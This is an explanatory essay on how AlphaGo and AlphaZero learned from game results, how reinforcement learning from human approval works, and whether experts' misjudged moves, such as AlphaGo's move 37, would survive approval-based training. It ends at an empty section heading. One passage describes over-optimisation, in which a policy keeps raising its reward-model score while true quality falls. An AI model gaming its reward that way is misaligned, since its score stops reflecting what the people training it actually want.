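# Engine moves that experts misjudged, and how a Go or chess program trained on expert approval would have fared

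## How a game program learns from wins, and how it could learn from approval

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from the London company DeepMind, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals in the world. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), recalled that professional commentators first took AlphaGo's now-famous move 37 in the second game for a mistake. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, later beat one of the best chess programs of its day, winning several games by giving up pieces for a long-term advantage.

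Both programs improved by playing games and learning from who won. Experts can also rate moves, and a program can learn to make the moves they rate highly. Companies train today's chatbots partly in this way. Whether a Go program trained on ratings could have found move 37 depends on how the two kinds of training work, and on which parts of the program learn from wins and which from ratings.

### Winning, and some vocabulary

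Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Players remove any group of opposing stones they completely surround, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Black moves first, so White receives extra points in compensation, 7.5 in AlphaGo's formal games. The half point makes a draw impossible. A win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty. In chess, a player wins by checkmate, an attack on the king that the opponent cannot escape, and many games between strong players end in a draw. In both games, the rules determine the result regardless of anyone's opinion.

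A computer could in principle work out perfect play by following every line to its end, but Go offers about 250 legal moves a turn over about 150 turns, and chess about 35 a turn over about 80 turns, which is too many lines to follow. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game programs, traces the usual solution to Alan Turing in the early 1950s. One function looks ahead, and another puts a number on the positions it reaches. The first function uses *tree search*, which runs through possible continuations and uses the results to choose a move. The number is a *value estimate*, the program's prediction of the final result from a given position. AlphaGo added a *policy*, which gives each legal move a probability. A move's probability before any search is its *prior*, and the search at first concentrates on moves with high priors. In *self-play*, the program trains on games against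 itself.

*Elo* ratings measure playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected scores. If the stronger player leads by d points, their expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a draw counting as half a win. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 230 points gives 79%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

### AlphaGo, stage by stage

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, described the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. They trained a neural network to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from 160,000 games played by strong players on an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, the network picked the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. They also trained a much cruder predictor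 on human games, which was right only 24% of the time but took two millionths of a second per move instead of three thousandths.

The next stage was self-play, in which a copy of the policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. It was trained with an *outcome reward*, a training signal determined only by the result of the game. Every move earned zero until the game ended, when the winner got +1 and the loser −1. The training procedure raised the probability of each move the network had made in a game it won, and lowered the probability of each move it had made in a game it lost. This penalized good moves in a lost game along with the blunder that lost it. But the team ran 10,000 batches of 128 games, and over that many games good moves turn up more often on the winning side. The improved policy beat the purely imitative one in more than 80% of their games.

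The team then trained a value network to predict who would win from a given position. They first used the results of the human games, but the network memorised them. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by a single stone and share a result, so the 30 million positions from 160,000 games amounted to far fewer independent examples. The team fixed this by generating over 30 million self-play games and taking one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones, close enough to rule out memorising.

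During a match, AlphaGo used these parts together to search the tree of possible moves. It repeatedly walked down the tree, preferring moves with a good average value so far, plus a bonus for those with a high prior and few visits. At the end of each walk, it averaged the value network's prediction for the position with the result of having the crude fast policy play the game to the end, where the rules determined the winner. After thousands of walks, AlphaGo played the move it had visited most.

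For the priors, the team used the network that imitated people, even though the self-play policy was the stronger player. The imitative network worked better inside the search, "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", as Silver and colleagues put it, while self-play had narrowed the other policy towards a single best move. The finished program therefore used what it learned from human games to decide where to search first, and what it learned from results to value the positions it reached. The fast playouts combined the two, choosing moves in a human manner and scoring the outcome by the rules. Without any search, the imitative network rated 1,517 Elo on the team's scale, against 2,890 for the full program on one machine.

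The AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol five months later had larger networks, and its value network now learned from fast games that the whole program, including its search, had played against itself. The team repeated this procedure several times. The value network therefore learned from the results of much better play.

### Without the human games

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, took the human games out altogether. Their AlphaGo Zero (2017) has one network, which starts from random settings and produces both the move probabilities and the value estimate. For every move of self-play the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations. The network then trains towards two targets: its value estimate should match the eventual winner, and its move probabilities should match the share of visits that the search gave each move. In symbols the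 training procedure minimises

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. Here z is the result (+1 or −1), v the value estimate, π the search's visit shares and p the policy. A search usually finds better moves than the bare policy does, so copying the search improves the policy, and a better policy makes the next search stronger.

Only one of AlphaGo Zero's training targets, the game result z, comes from outside the program. The policy is trained to match the output of a search, the search uses value estimates, and those estimates are trained to predict z. All of the program's preferences among moves therefore derive from who won.

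After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. The ratings below come from a tournament that Silver and colleagues ran at five seconds a move, using a larger network trained for 40 days.

| Program | Date | What it took from human games | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | Priors and fast playouts | 3,144 |
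| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | Priors and fast playouts | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | A starting point for training, and fast playouts | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Nothing | 5,185 |

Hardware, network design and length of training changed along with the use of human data, so the table does not isolate the effect of that data. For a cleaner comparison in the same paper, the team trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design to predict human moves. This network predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's ever did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of self-play.

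AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explained that the best chess programs of the time judged positions by features that grandmasters and programmers had written by hand. AlphaZero was given only the rules. A draw scored 0, so AlphaZero estimated the expected score instead of the chance of winning. The full account of the work, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reported a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, in which AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

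### A reward made of approval

A game program could instead learn from an *approval reward*, a training signal that depends on how highly a judge rates a move or position. The judge, called the *rater*, is usually a person but can also be a program.

Asking a rater about every move is impractical. AlphaGo's self-play stage alone took 1.28 million games, or about 190 million moves. At four seconds per move, one rater working nonstop would need about 24 years to judge them all. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way around this that has since become standard. In its experiments with Atari video games and simulated robots, a person watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. The team used these choices to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts raters' judgements,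 and the program then learned by trial and error to get higher scores from the reward model. People judged less than 1% of what the program did, which took them between half an hour and five hours per task.

They asked for comparisons because people found these easier in some tasks than giving a number. To get from comparisons to numbers they used the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If the model gives option A the score r(A) and option B the score r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

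P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose a professional sees a Go position with two candidate moves, and the reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1), about 73%, that the professional will choose the first move. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the professional takes the first move and 1.31 if she takes the second, in which case training moves the two scores closer together.

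This is the Elo formula in other units, as Christiano and colleagues point out, with one point of reward worth about 174 points of Elo. But an Elo gap predicts who will win a game, whereas a reward gap predicts which option a rater will pick. The reward gap is therefore large when nearly all professionals agree that one move is slightly better than another, and zero when they split evenly over a move that in fact wins the game. Rewards also have no fixed zero point, since adding the same amount to all of them changes no prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore calls a reward model a proxy and warns against reading it as an absolute measurement.

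The last step is to train the policy against the reward model. Too much of this training leads to *over-optimisation*, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls, because the policy has drifted into behaviour that the reward model scores wrongly. In training language models, the usual defence is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In *Lecture 1* of a course on the subject, Lambert writes the goal as the expected reward minus β times the distance between the new policy and the old, so a larger β keeps the two closer together. Christiano and colleagues instead kept collecting fresh comparisons of the program's latest behaviour, so that raters could correct the reward model where the program had begun to exploit it.

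Approval has an advantage over results because a rater could score each move of a Go game, while the outcome gives the program only one number per game. In some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, programs that learned from human comparisons did better than programs that learned from the true score, which the team attributed to people giving credit along the way.

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it played a large part in making ChatGPT usable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it alongside a newer method that trains language models on answers a computer can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. This is effectively an outcome reward, so developers now train on both human approval and outcomes, often with the same model.

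### Example, opponent, judge

People can play several roles in a game program's training, and these are easily confused. In the first stage of its training, AlphaGo learned by copying people. Chatbots likewise start by learning to reproduce existing good answers, a stage that McGill University's *Lecture 23* describes as identical to imitation learning. The AlphaGo Zero team was referring to this kind of copying when it remarked that expert data may put a ceiling on a system's performance.

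DeepMind's programs trained by playing against themselves, but a program that trained by playing against professionals would still be learning from results. The professional's skill would affect which positions came up and how hard they were to win, but the rules would still determine who had won.

An approval reward needs a person to act as judge. This differs from copying expert moves because the judge looks at the program's own proposal, and may approve of a move that she would not have found herself. A recorded expert move can be read as a preference for that move over some 250 others, but the expert never saw what the program would have played. One of the main reasons Christiano and colleagues gave for their method is that it suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour without being able to demonstrate it. Whether it also lets a program go far beyond its judges is disputed.

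People did judge AlphaGo's play. Fan Hui reviewed one of his informal games against the program and preferred the reply AlphaGo had predicted to the one he had played. The commentators in Seoul judged move 37 within minutes. None of these judgements changed the weights of the networks that chose the moves. If DeepMind had trained AlphaGo and AlphaZero on experts' ratings of their moves instead of on wins and losses, how strong would the programs have become, and would they still have played the moves that experts misjudged?

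## Move 37 in the second game against Lee Sedol

A move is *misjudged* here if competent experts called it bad when they first saw it and later evidence shows it was good. Move 37 is the standard example. It was a good move, but expert reactions that day were more mixed than in most retellings, and the move probably explains little of AlphaGo's win.

### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

AlphaGo played Black in the second game, on 10 March 2016. Move 37 (numbered across both players' moves) was halfway up the board, on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, counting the outermost line as the first. It was diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth line, on the side facing the centre. Players call this a shoulder hit, and it presses the white stone towards the edge. White usually extends underneath and takes territory along the side, while Black gets a row of stones facing the middle.

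Whether this exchange is good for Black depends on how far from the edge it happens. White stones along the third line enclose two points of territory for every line of the side they cover, and stones along the fourth line enclose three. A shoulder hit on the fifth line therefore concedes half as much territory again as one on the fourth. In return, Black gets influence in the centre, where territory is hardest to secure. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, said in a 2020 interview that players learn from a very young age to make shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints his account among 26 stories about AI systems that surprised the people who worked on them.

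The rule had exceptions. A poster in emeraldemon's Go forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* pointed out that the Japanese professional Takemiya had reduced opponents' positions from as high as the sixth line when building a large centre, and thought Takemiya would have approved of move 37.

Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, explained the same day how move 37 helped Black. At move 15 AlphaGo had played a peep, a threat to cut between two enemy stones, much earlier than professionals usually do. It added a stone there at move 29, and move 37 made the whole sequence work. Black ended up with ten points of territory in the area.

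Hassabis wrote in his anniversary article that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win. AlphaGo had probably not calculated that far. In the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo* (transcribed by Coconote), a member of the team says that the deepest lines in the search typically ran 50 or 60 moves ahead. Any benefit from the stone beyond that point came from luck or from the value network's general estimates of which positions win.

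### What people said at the time

Michael Redmond, a top-ranked (9 dan) American professional, commentated on DeepMind's English broadcast with Chris Garlock of the American Go E-Journal. When move 37 arrived, Redmond put the stone on the demonstration board and then moved it to another point, as if he had been given the wrong position. In the documentary, one commentator calls the move very surprising, and another speaker says, "I thought it was a mistake." Someone else had not expected a shoulder hit on the fifth line and does not know whether it is good or bad. Within the same few minutes, the move is also called "exciting" and "original". The film cuts between several broadcasts and the transcript does not name the speakers, so it is unclear from the transcript which of these remarks were Redmond's.

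Hassabis's phrase, that commentators "initially thought it was a mistake", could mean that they thought the move was bad or that they thought the stone was on the wrong point. A DeepMind engineer, Aja Huang, placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. Silver recalled that Go players were so shocked that they wondered whether the operator had slipped, and Inverse, in an article on the documentary, likewise wrote that the announcers suspected Huang. In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, a commentator calls the move original while checking his screens for an error. People who suspect a misplaced stone cannot believe the program chose the move. Their reaction is unfavorable, but they have not yet judged the move itself.

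Outright condemnation is harder to find. In the documentary a Go player, apparently the European champion Fan Hui, says that humans would never play the move because it is "just bad", and that "we don't know why". He soon adds that a move people think is bad may be fine for AlphaGo. He was telling an interviewer about his first reaction, not commentating live. The forum thread has a harsher story, but from a much poorer source. A poster had seen comments that Gu Li, a leading Chinese professional, and others had laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves and rated it as the work of a professional of the fourth or fifth grade out of nine. The poster was asking whether that was move 37.

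DeepMind's staff in London were no surer about the move than the commentators. Marc Lanctot, a researcher who watched there, described the reaction in an account for Dharna and colleagues. His colleague Lucas Baker, who was explaining the games to the office, paused, taken aback, and then tried to work out why AlphaGo had chosen a move he said he would not expect to see in a human game. The group discussed AlphaGo's possible plan for the next hour or two. Lanctot realized how unexpected the move was only when he saw the public reaction, which included T-shirts.

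Lee Sedol was away from the board, smoking, when Huang placed the stone. Lee then thought for more than 12 minutes, where a player would normally take one or two. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) reports his comments on the whole game at that evening's press conference: he was "quite speechless", had never felt that he was leading, and thought AlphaGo had played a near-perfect game. His best-known remark on the move, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative", comes from the documentary, though retellings often treat the two occasions as one.

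The move "really took me by surprise", Redmond told the American Go E-Journal the next day, and he was pretty sure it had surprised Lee too. He was pleased with AlphaGo's opening. Its games against Fan Hui had struck him as too orthodox, but these moves were unconventional and put Lee under pressure from the start.

There is therefore good evidence that experts were surprised and that some suspected a misplaced stone. The only evidence that they called the move bad is one player's later account of his first reaction and a forum rumour. Move 37 only just counts as misjudged under a strict reading of the definition. It might still have done badly under an approval reward, because raters usually have to choose between options. A professional who was unsure about move 37 would probably have picked a conventional move over it if they had to choose on the spot.

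### One in ten thousand

Almost all the commentators said that no human would have chosen move 37. A DeepMind researcher says in the documentary that he checked AlphaGo's own estimate and found that it put the probability of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Redmond reported the same figure on 11 March and said that one of the programmers had found it in the files.

This number is the move's prior, which AlphaGo took from the network that imitated people. It estimates how likely a human was to play the move, not AlphaGo's chance of winning. Despite the low prior, AlphaGo ranked the move first after searching. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must have had a very high value in the search to outweigh that prior.

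DeepMind has not always worded this probability carefully. The *AlphaGo* page on Google DeepMind's website gives move 37 "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used", which a reader could take as the chance that AlphaGo would play it. Fan Hui described it more clearly in the Google Arts & Culture piece, as the chance of "a player selecting that move".

Some papers give a different probability of a human playing the move. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) puts it at close to one in ten million, citing an article in *Wired*. That is a thousand times lower than the correct figure of one in ten thousand, which appears in the documentary, on the company's website and in Redmond's interview from the day after the game.

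With 36 stones on the board and no captures, 325 points were empty, and a player choosing among them at random would pick any given one about 0.3% of the time. The network estimated that a strong human was about 30 times less likely than that to choose this point. So it had learned from human games that people actively avoid such moves.

The probability of 1 in 10,000 given for move 37 does not support the claim that no human could have played it. Most positions contain many moves that people avoid, and their small probabilities add up. If 100 of the empty points each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, a human would choose one of them in about 1% of positions, or once or twice in a game of 150 moves. DeepMind gives the same figure for move 78 of the fourth game, which Lee himself played three days later in the only game he won.

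### How strong it was, and how much it mattered

The best later evidence comes from KataGo, a free Go program that learns mainly from self-play and is much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have played one other exchange (a move and its reply) first, and then the same shoulder hit. Before any search, a recent KataGo network gives move 37 a prior probability of about 25%, roughly 2,500 times the prior from AlphaGo's network, which had learned from human games.

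KataGo's opinion deserves weight because the best human needs a handicap of about two stones to compete with it. In July 2026 it played three games against Shin Jinseo, the top-ranked player in the world, who received two stones, a handicap no professional would need against another human. KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards and had 20 seconds a move, while Shin had five hours, as the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). Shin lost the first game and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points, according to the Korean journalist 권 (2026) in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*.

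Move 37 is also the kind of move that such programs judge best. Engines still sometimes miscalculate long, sharp fights, where professionals occasionally outread them. But this shoulder hit does not start a fight, and its likely continuations are simple enough for a professional to see them all. The hard part is judging whether the resulting shapes will favour Black over the next 50 to 100 moves. This helps to explain why the commentators could not decide whether the move was good, since there was no refutation or forced gain to find.

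Hassabis called the move "decisive". KataGo's estimate of who is winning hardly changes around move 37, but this alone is no criticism of the move. The estimate already assumes good play by both sides, so only errors change it much. A good move can decide a game if the alternatives are clearly worse or if the opponent answers it badly. KataGo rates several other moves for Black about as highly, and it rates Lee's reply, which he spent 12 minutes considering, as the best available. On this analysis, the move was very good but not necessary.

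Accounts from the match disagree about where Lee lost the game, and none of those cited here singles out move 37 as the reason. Redmond thought that Lee had a good chance until the middle game and then played a few slack moves, while AlphaGo built up its lead almost unnoticed. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), Google's log of the match, the Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk blamed mistakes that Lee made in overtime. The forum thread quotes another professional, Myungwan Kim, as saying around move 150 that Lee had made no mistakes, except perhaps in not starting a fight at the top. The British Go Association thought AlphaGo had outclassed Lee in the centre during the middle game. The American Go E-Journal reported Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo was confident from about halfway, when the professional commentators still could not tell who was ahead. Lee was only a few points behind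 when he resigned.

The move may have helped AlphaGo by using up Lee's time. Each player had two hours, followed by three overtime periods of 60 seconds. Lee spent about ten minutes more on his reply than it would normally take, a twelfth of his main time. He finished the game in his last overtime period, while AlphaGo was still in its first. If Yoo was right about the overtime mistakes, those ten minutes might have helped Lee. But this is speculation, and the benefit to AlphaGo would have come more from the move's strangeness than from its strength.

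Professionals quickly came to accept AlphaGo's style. In September 2016 DeepMind published detailed commentaries by Fan Hui, Gu Li and another Chinese professional, Zhou Ruiyang, on all five games. *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (Garlock, 2016) quoted Fan Hui as saying that they found the program's ideas "both exciting and inspiring". If the rumour about Gu Li's laughter was true, he had changed his mind within six months. In 2020 Silver said that players considered a move like 37 reasonable and that it had become part of Go knowledge.

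### Ten years later

By its tenth anniversary, in March 2026, the move's fame far exceeded its importance in the game. Hassabis wrote that this single move had demonstrated the potential of AI, and he used "Move 37 moment" as a general term for a machine discovery, applying it to a new way to multiply matrices. He also wrote that a new strategy within Go falls short of true original invention, which would mean inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go. In August, Dharna and colleagues opened their collection with move 37 and described it as defying "centuries of conventional wisdom".

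Dean (2026), who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell University, gave a more sober assessment in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*. She wrote in November that AlphaGo consisted of fairly standard parts, most of them familiar to her students, and largely agreed with a DeepMind engineer in the documentary who called it "a very, very simple program". People who work with Go engines are also somewhat less impressed by the move than they once were. They still think it was very good, but engines have since changed how professionals play the opening far more than this shoulder hit did.

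Engines can still surprise the best players. Shin studies with AI for more than ten hours a day, and his moves match its recommendations 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%. Yet after his first game against KataGo, he said its third move was completely unexpected and had undone all his preparation. When he saw it, he thought of asking to restart the game.

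## Other moves that experts condemned, and when the experts were right

Move 37 and most of the other famous engine moves are borderline cases, so the definition needs to be stricter. A move is misjudged if competent judges called it bad before they knew the result, and evidence other than the win later shows that it was good. Surprise alone does not qualify. The timing matters because people who know that a program won tend to look for merit in its strange moves. The win is weak evidence because players regularly win games in which they made mistakes.

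### AlphaZero gives up a knight

DeepMind announced AlphaZero's chess results in December 2017 and published ten of its wins against Stockfish. New In Chess compared the effect on chess players to a brief visit from friendly aliens. In the last of these games, AlphaZero played White and gave up a pawn in the opening. By move 18 its knight stood on h6, close to Black's king, where a bishop protected it from a distance. Stockfish then pushed a pawn to g5, which blocked the bishop and exposed the knight to capture.

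The knight could have gone back to g4, as a poster noted in the forum thread *AlphaZero vs Stockfish*. AlphaZero moved a rook to e1 instead, and Black's king took the knight. Players usually count a knight as three pawns, so White was now the equivalent of four pawns behind. In return, Black's king stood on the edge of the board, and a black rook and knight on the other wing were still on their starting squares. That knight stayed there until move 36, and the rook never moved.

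AlphaZero's queen gave check and then, on move 26, retreated to h1, the corner of the board. The forum poster FWCC, in *AlphaZero SF game 10 Does Your Engine Find 29Qh3?*, described the queen as out of play and the position as something from science fiction. But the queen in the corner supported a bishop's advance to e4. AlphaZero exchanged that bishop for one of the defenders of Black's king, and the queen came out again to h3. By move 31 Stockfish was a knight and two pawns ahead, but its king was exposed and it had a rook that took no part in the game. It then had to give material back. At move 39, twenty moves after the sacrifice, AlphaZero had a rook against a knight, and it won on move 56.

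Grandmasters loved this. The Spanish grandmaster Illescas (2018), who had worked on Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, gave the rook move two exclamation marks. He compared it to the play of Mikhail Tal, a world champion famous for his sacrifices, and wrote that until then only humans had used such a long-term strategy. In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's article on the finished work (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), Kasparov said that the program "plays with a very dynamic style, much like my own". In the same article, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler compared studying the games to finding the secret notebooks of a great player from the past.

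So the knight sacrifice is not a misjudged move. None of these experts condemned it, though all of them knew who had won. AlphaZero broke the convention that a player should not fall far behind in material without a quick return, but chess engines followed that convention more than great attacking players did. Grandmasters might well have approved of the move without knowing the result, but nobody tested this.

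Other engines' evaluations are the nearest thing to a judgment made without knowing the result, and they differed. Illescas found that Komodo, a rival of Stockfish, gave White an advantage after searching for a while from the position after AlphaZero's next move, while Stockfish scored the same position as balanced. In the forum thread, one poster's engine chose the rook move in under a second and, after 45 seconds, put White about 1.6 pawns ahead. The queen's later move to h3 was harder for engines to evaluate. A version of Stockfish examined 28 billion positions and scored it and three alternatives as exactly equal, while Komodo, with one setting changed, chose it within seconds and eventually put White about 1.3 pawns ahead. Another poster pointed out that Black's weak moves had made the queen move possible.

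None of the engines in these checks rated White as worse, which supports the sacrifice. The move also looks less alien, because an ordinary program on a home computer could find it.

Illescas was less impressed by a second celebrated sacrifice from the same match, AlphaZero's offer of a bishop on move 21. He wrote that quieter moves would also have given White a big advantage, because Stockfish had made a serious mistake on move 11. Any opening book would have prevented that mistake, but Stockfish played without one.

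### The argument about the match

The missing opening book was one of several complaints. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's creators, objected that a fixed minute per move made Stockfish's time management useless, that the version was a year old, and that it had far too little memory for its number of processor threads. ChessBase's *alpha zero comparing orang utans and apples* (2017) took its title from his verdict on the comparison. DeepMind addressed most of the complaints in a longer match in early 2018, which *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) describes in detail.

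| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game, plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's memory for positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Stockfish's endgame tables | No | Yes |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57% |
| Elo lead that this score implies | About 100 | About 50 |

Romstad had correctly predicted many more draws under normal conditions. The share of draws rose from 72% to 84%, and AlphaZero's implied lead fell by about half. DeepMind had also updated AlphaZero between the matches, so the change in conditions may not account for the whole difference.

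AlphaZero was still clearly the stronger program. It did about as well against a newer Stockfish, and it beat a version with a strong opening book, although that version won a substantial number of games when AlphaZero had Black. AlphaZero also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and Stockfish outscored it only when given thirty times as long as AlphaZero.

All this is good evidence of the two programs' relative strength, but much weaker evidence of the quality of any single move. A program that scores 57% over a thousand games must be choosing better moves than its opponent on average, but some of the moves in its wins will still be poor.

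### A wandering king, enormous bets and an abandoned country

AlphaZero's shogi is a better candidate than its chess. Yoshiharu Habu, the only player to have held all seven major shogi titles, said that some of its moves, such as bringing the king to the centre of the board, went against shogi theory. To a human they seemed to put the king in danger, yet AlphaZero stayed in control. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion. Unlike the chess grandmasters, Habu was describing moves he had been trained to consider wrong. But he too spoke after the match, and the article gives no independent analysis of the king moves.

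Poker experts had condemned a whole practice, the overbet, before a program used it. An overbet is a bet larger than the money already in the pot. Libratus, which beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100. According to Noam Brown, one of its developers, a person would usually bet between $25 and $100. In an account that Dharna and colleagues reprint, Brown says strong players had long ignored overbets because they associated them with very bad players. The professionals said after the match that they would use overbets more, and the bets have since become much more common in high-stakes games.

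Overbetting therefore comes closer to meeting the definition than anything AlphaZero did in chess. The judgement came before the match, and people who play for their own money have adopted overbetting, which is evidence for it beyond the program's win, though the account comes from the program's developer. Overbetting is also hard to rate one move at a time, because a huge bet works only if the player makes it with the right balance of strong hands and bluffs. A rater who sees one such bet cannot tell whether it belongs to a sound strategy or a beginner's.

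The strangest example comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers compete for territory and can build new units only in their home countries. In 2022 Meta released Diplodocus, a program for the version in which players may not talk to one another. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on a sister program, recalled a game in which Diplodocus, playing England, abandoned its entire homeland to push into areas easier to defend. It later fought its way back and finished in an extremely strong position.

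A good result in one game does not show that leaving home was right. Zijlstra's own experience better supports the general idea. When attacked, he began heading for safe areas instead of defending his home, and for a long time this helped him match the program's results in a tournament.

Zijlstra was less willing to copy the way Diplodocus played Germany, as a naval power with its western border almost undefended. The plan worked partly because most people playing France did not see a fleet-based Germany as a threat and left it alone. Zijlstra suspects that he and other experts would improve their average results by adopting it, but he avoids it because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. He prefers steadier results to a better average, whereas the program was not trained to favor steadier results.

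### AlphaGo's mistakes in games four and five

AlphaGo lost only the fourth game of its match against Lee Sedol. According to Google's log of the match, it had a strong position for the first half of the game. Lee then played move 78, which Redmond called "really brilliant", and the commentators judged AlphaGo's reply, move 79, a mistake. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

A loss does not prove that a move was bad, just as a win does not prove that one was good. But the rules of Go provide a better argument that AlphaGo made a mistake. Go has no dice or hidden cards, and the half point rules out a draw, so with perfect play every position is won for one side or the other. A player in a winning position can lose only by making a mistake. If AlphaGo was winning before move 78, it still had a winning reply to Lee's move, so it must have gone wrong at move 79 or later, as the commentators said.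 Lee's move, however brilliant, could not have won the game by itself. The argument depends on the commentators being right about the position before move 78, and it does not show whether move 79 itself was the mistake.

An approval reward would have worked well here. A professional who marked down AlphaGo's reply would have given the program correct feedback on that particular move, whereas the outcome reward was a single −1 for the whole game.

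A case from the fifth game is harder to settle. Redmond said AlphaGo's move 48 looked like a mistake, similar to the one in the middle of the board in game four. Google's summary added that it could have been "a creative and effective new move". AlphaGo won after 280 moves, in a game so close that commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead.

Redmond's view deserves more weight than Google's, since he made a specific comparison while the company was describing its own program. He also thought AlphaGo played very well afterwards, so it could have won despite the move. But neither he nor Google gave an analysis that would settle the matter.

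By then AlphaGo's reputation was influencing how people saw its moves. After the fourth game, the Korean professional Song Taegon said that players had begun to rethink moves they had considered bad. A week earlier, a professional would probably have called move 48 a mistake without considering it further.

### Moves that give away points but not the game

Go players also complain about slack moves, which give up a few points for no visible reason. A program trained on wins and losses may play many of these near the end of a game it is winning. Silver and colleagues write that AlphaGo Zero "estimates and optimises the probability of winning", not the margin of victory.

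Suppose Black can end a fight safely, with a 99% chance of winning by half a point, or play on for another eight points, with a 97% chance of winning. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, the safe move has an expected reward of 0.98 and the greedy move 0.94, so the program should play the safe move. When all the sensible moves are nearly certain to win, their expected rewards are almost equal, so the program may choose one that gives up points.

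A professional who calls the safe move slack may accept that it gives up eight points and that Black should still win, as the program calculates, but disagree with the program's aim. People have good reason to want a bigger lead, because extra points protect them when they miscount or slip under time pressure. Zijlstra's refusal to play the German opening is a similar disagreement about aims, though his caution somewhat lowers his average performance.

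Telling raters to pick the move more likely to win, whatever the margin, could avoid the problem. But they would then have to tell a 99% chance of winning from a 97% chance by eye, which is much harder than counting eight points. The professional's instinct to keep the points is also sometimes right, even if winning is all that matters. If the program has overestimated its chances, it may need the eight points it gave away.

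A slack move is therefore a poor example of expert misjudgement. It may be a perfect way to win, even though it is bad for winning by as much as possible. Raters who marked it down would train the program to maximise its margin of victory, when only winning counts under the rules.

### Which cases people remember

People retell the story of a condemned move when it turns out to be good. If professionals condemned twenty of a program's moves and were right about eighteen, the two good moves would become famous, and later readers would conclude that experts cannot judge engines. In the collection by Dharna and colleagues, the entry on AlphaGo is about move 37. AlphaGo's poor reply in game four surprised people too, but a program's mistake makes a less interesting story.

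Selection was even stronger in chess. ChessBase complained that DeepMind had published only ten of the hundred games from 2017, all ten of them AlphaZero wins, without the program's evaluations. Grandmasters formed their first impressions of AlphaZero's style from games in which every risk had paid off, and they could not know from those games whether similar sacrifices had led to nothing in some of the 72 draws. For the 2018 match, DeepMind first released twenty games that Sadler had picked and then a larger set of 210.

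The Lee Sedol match doesn't support the idea that experts are usually wrong when they object to an engine's move. It offers only three examples, of which move 37 was good, the reply to Lee's move 78 was probably bad, and move 48 of the fifth game is unsettled. These are also moves that people remembered, so they may not be typical. A fair count would list every move that commentators condemned during play and check each one with a strong engine.

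### How far professionals are from the engines

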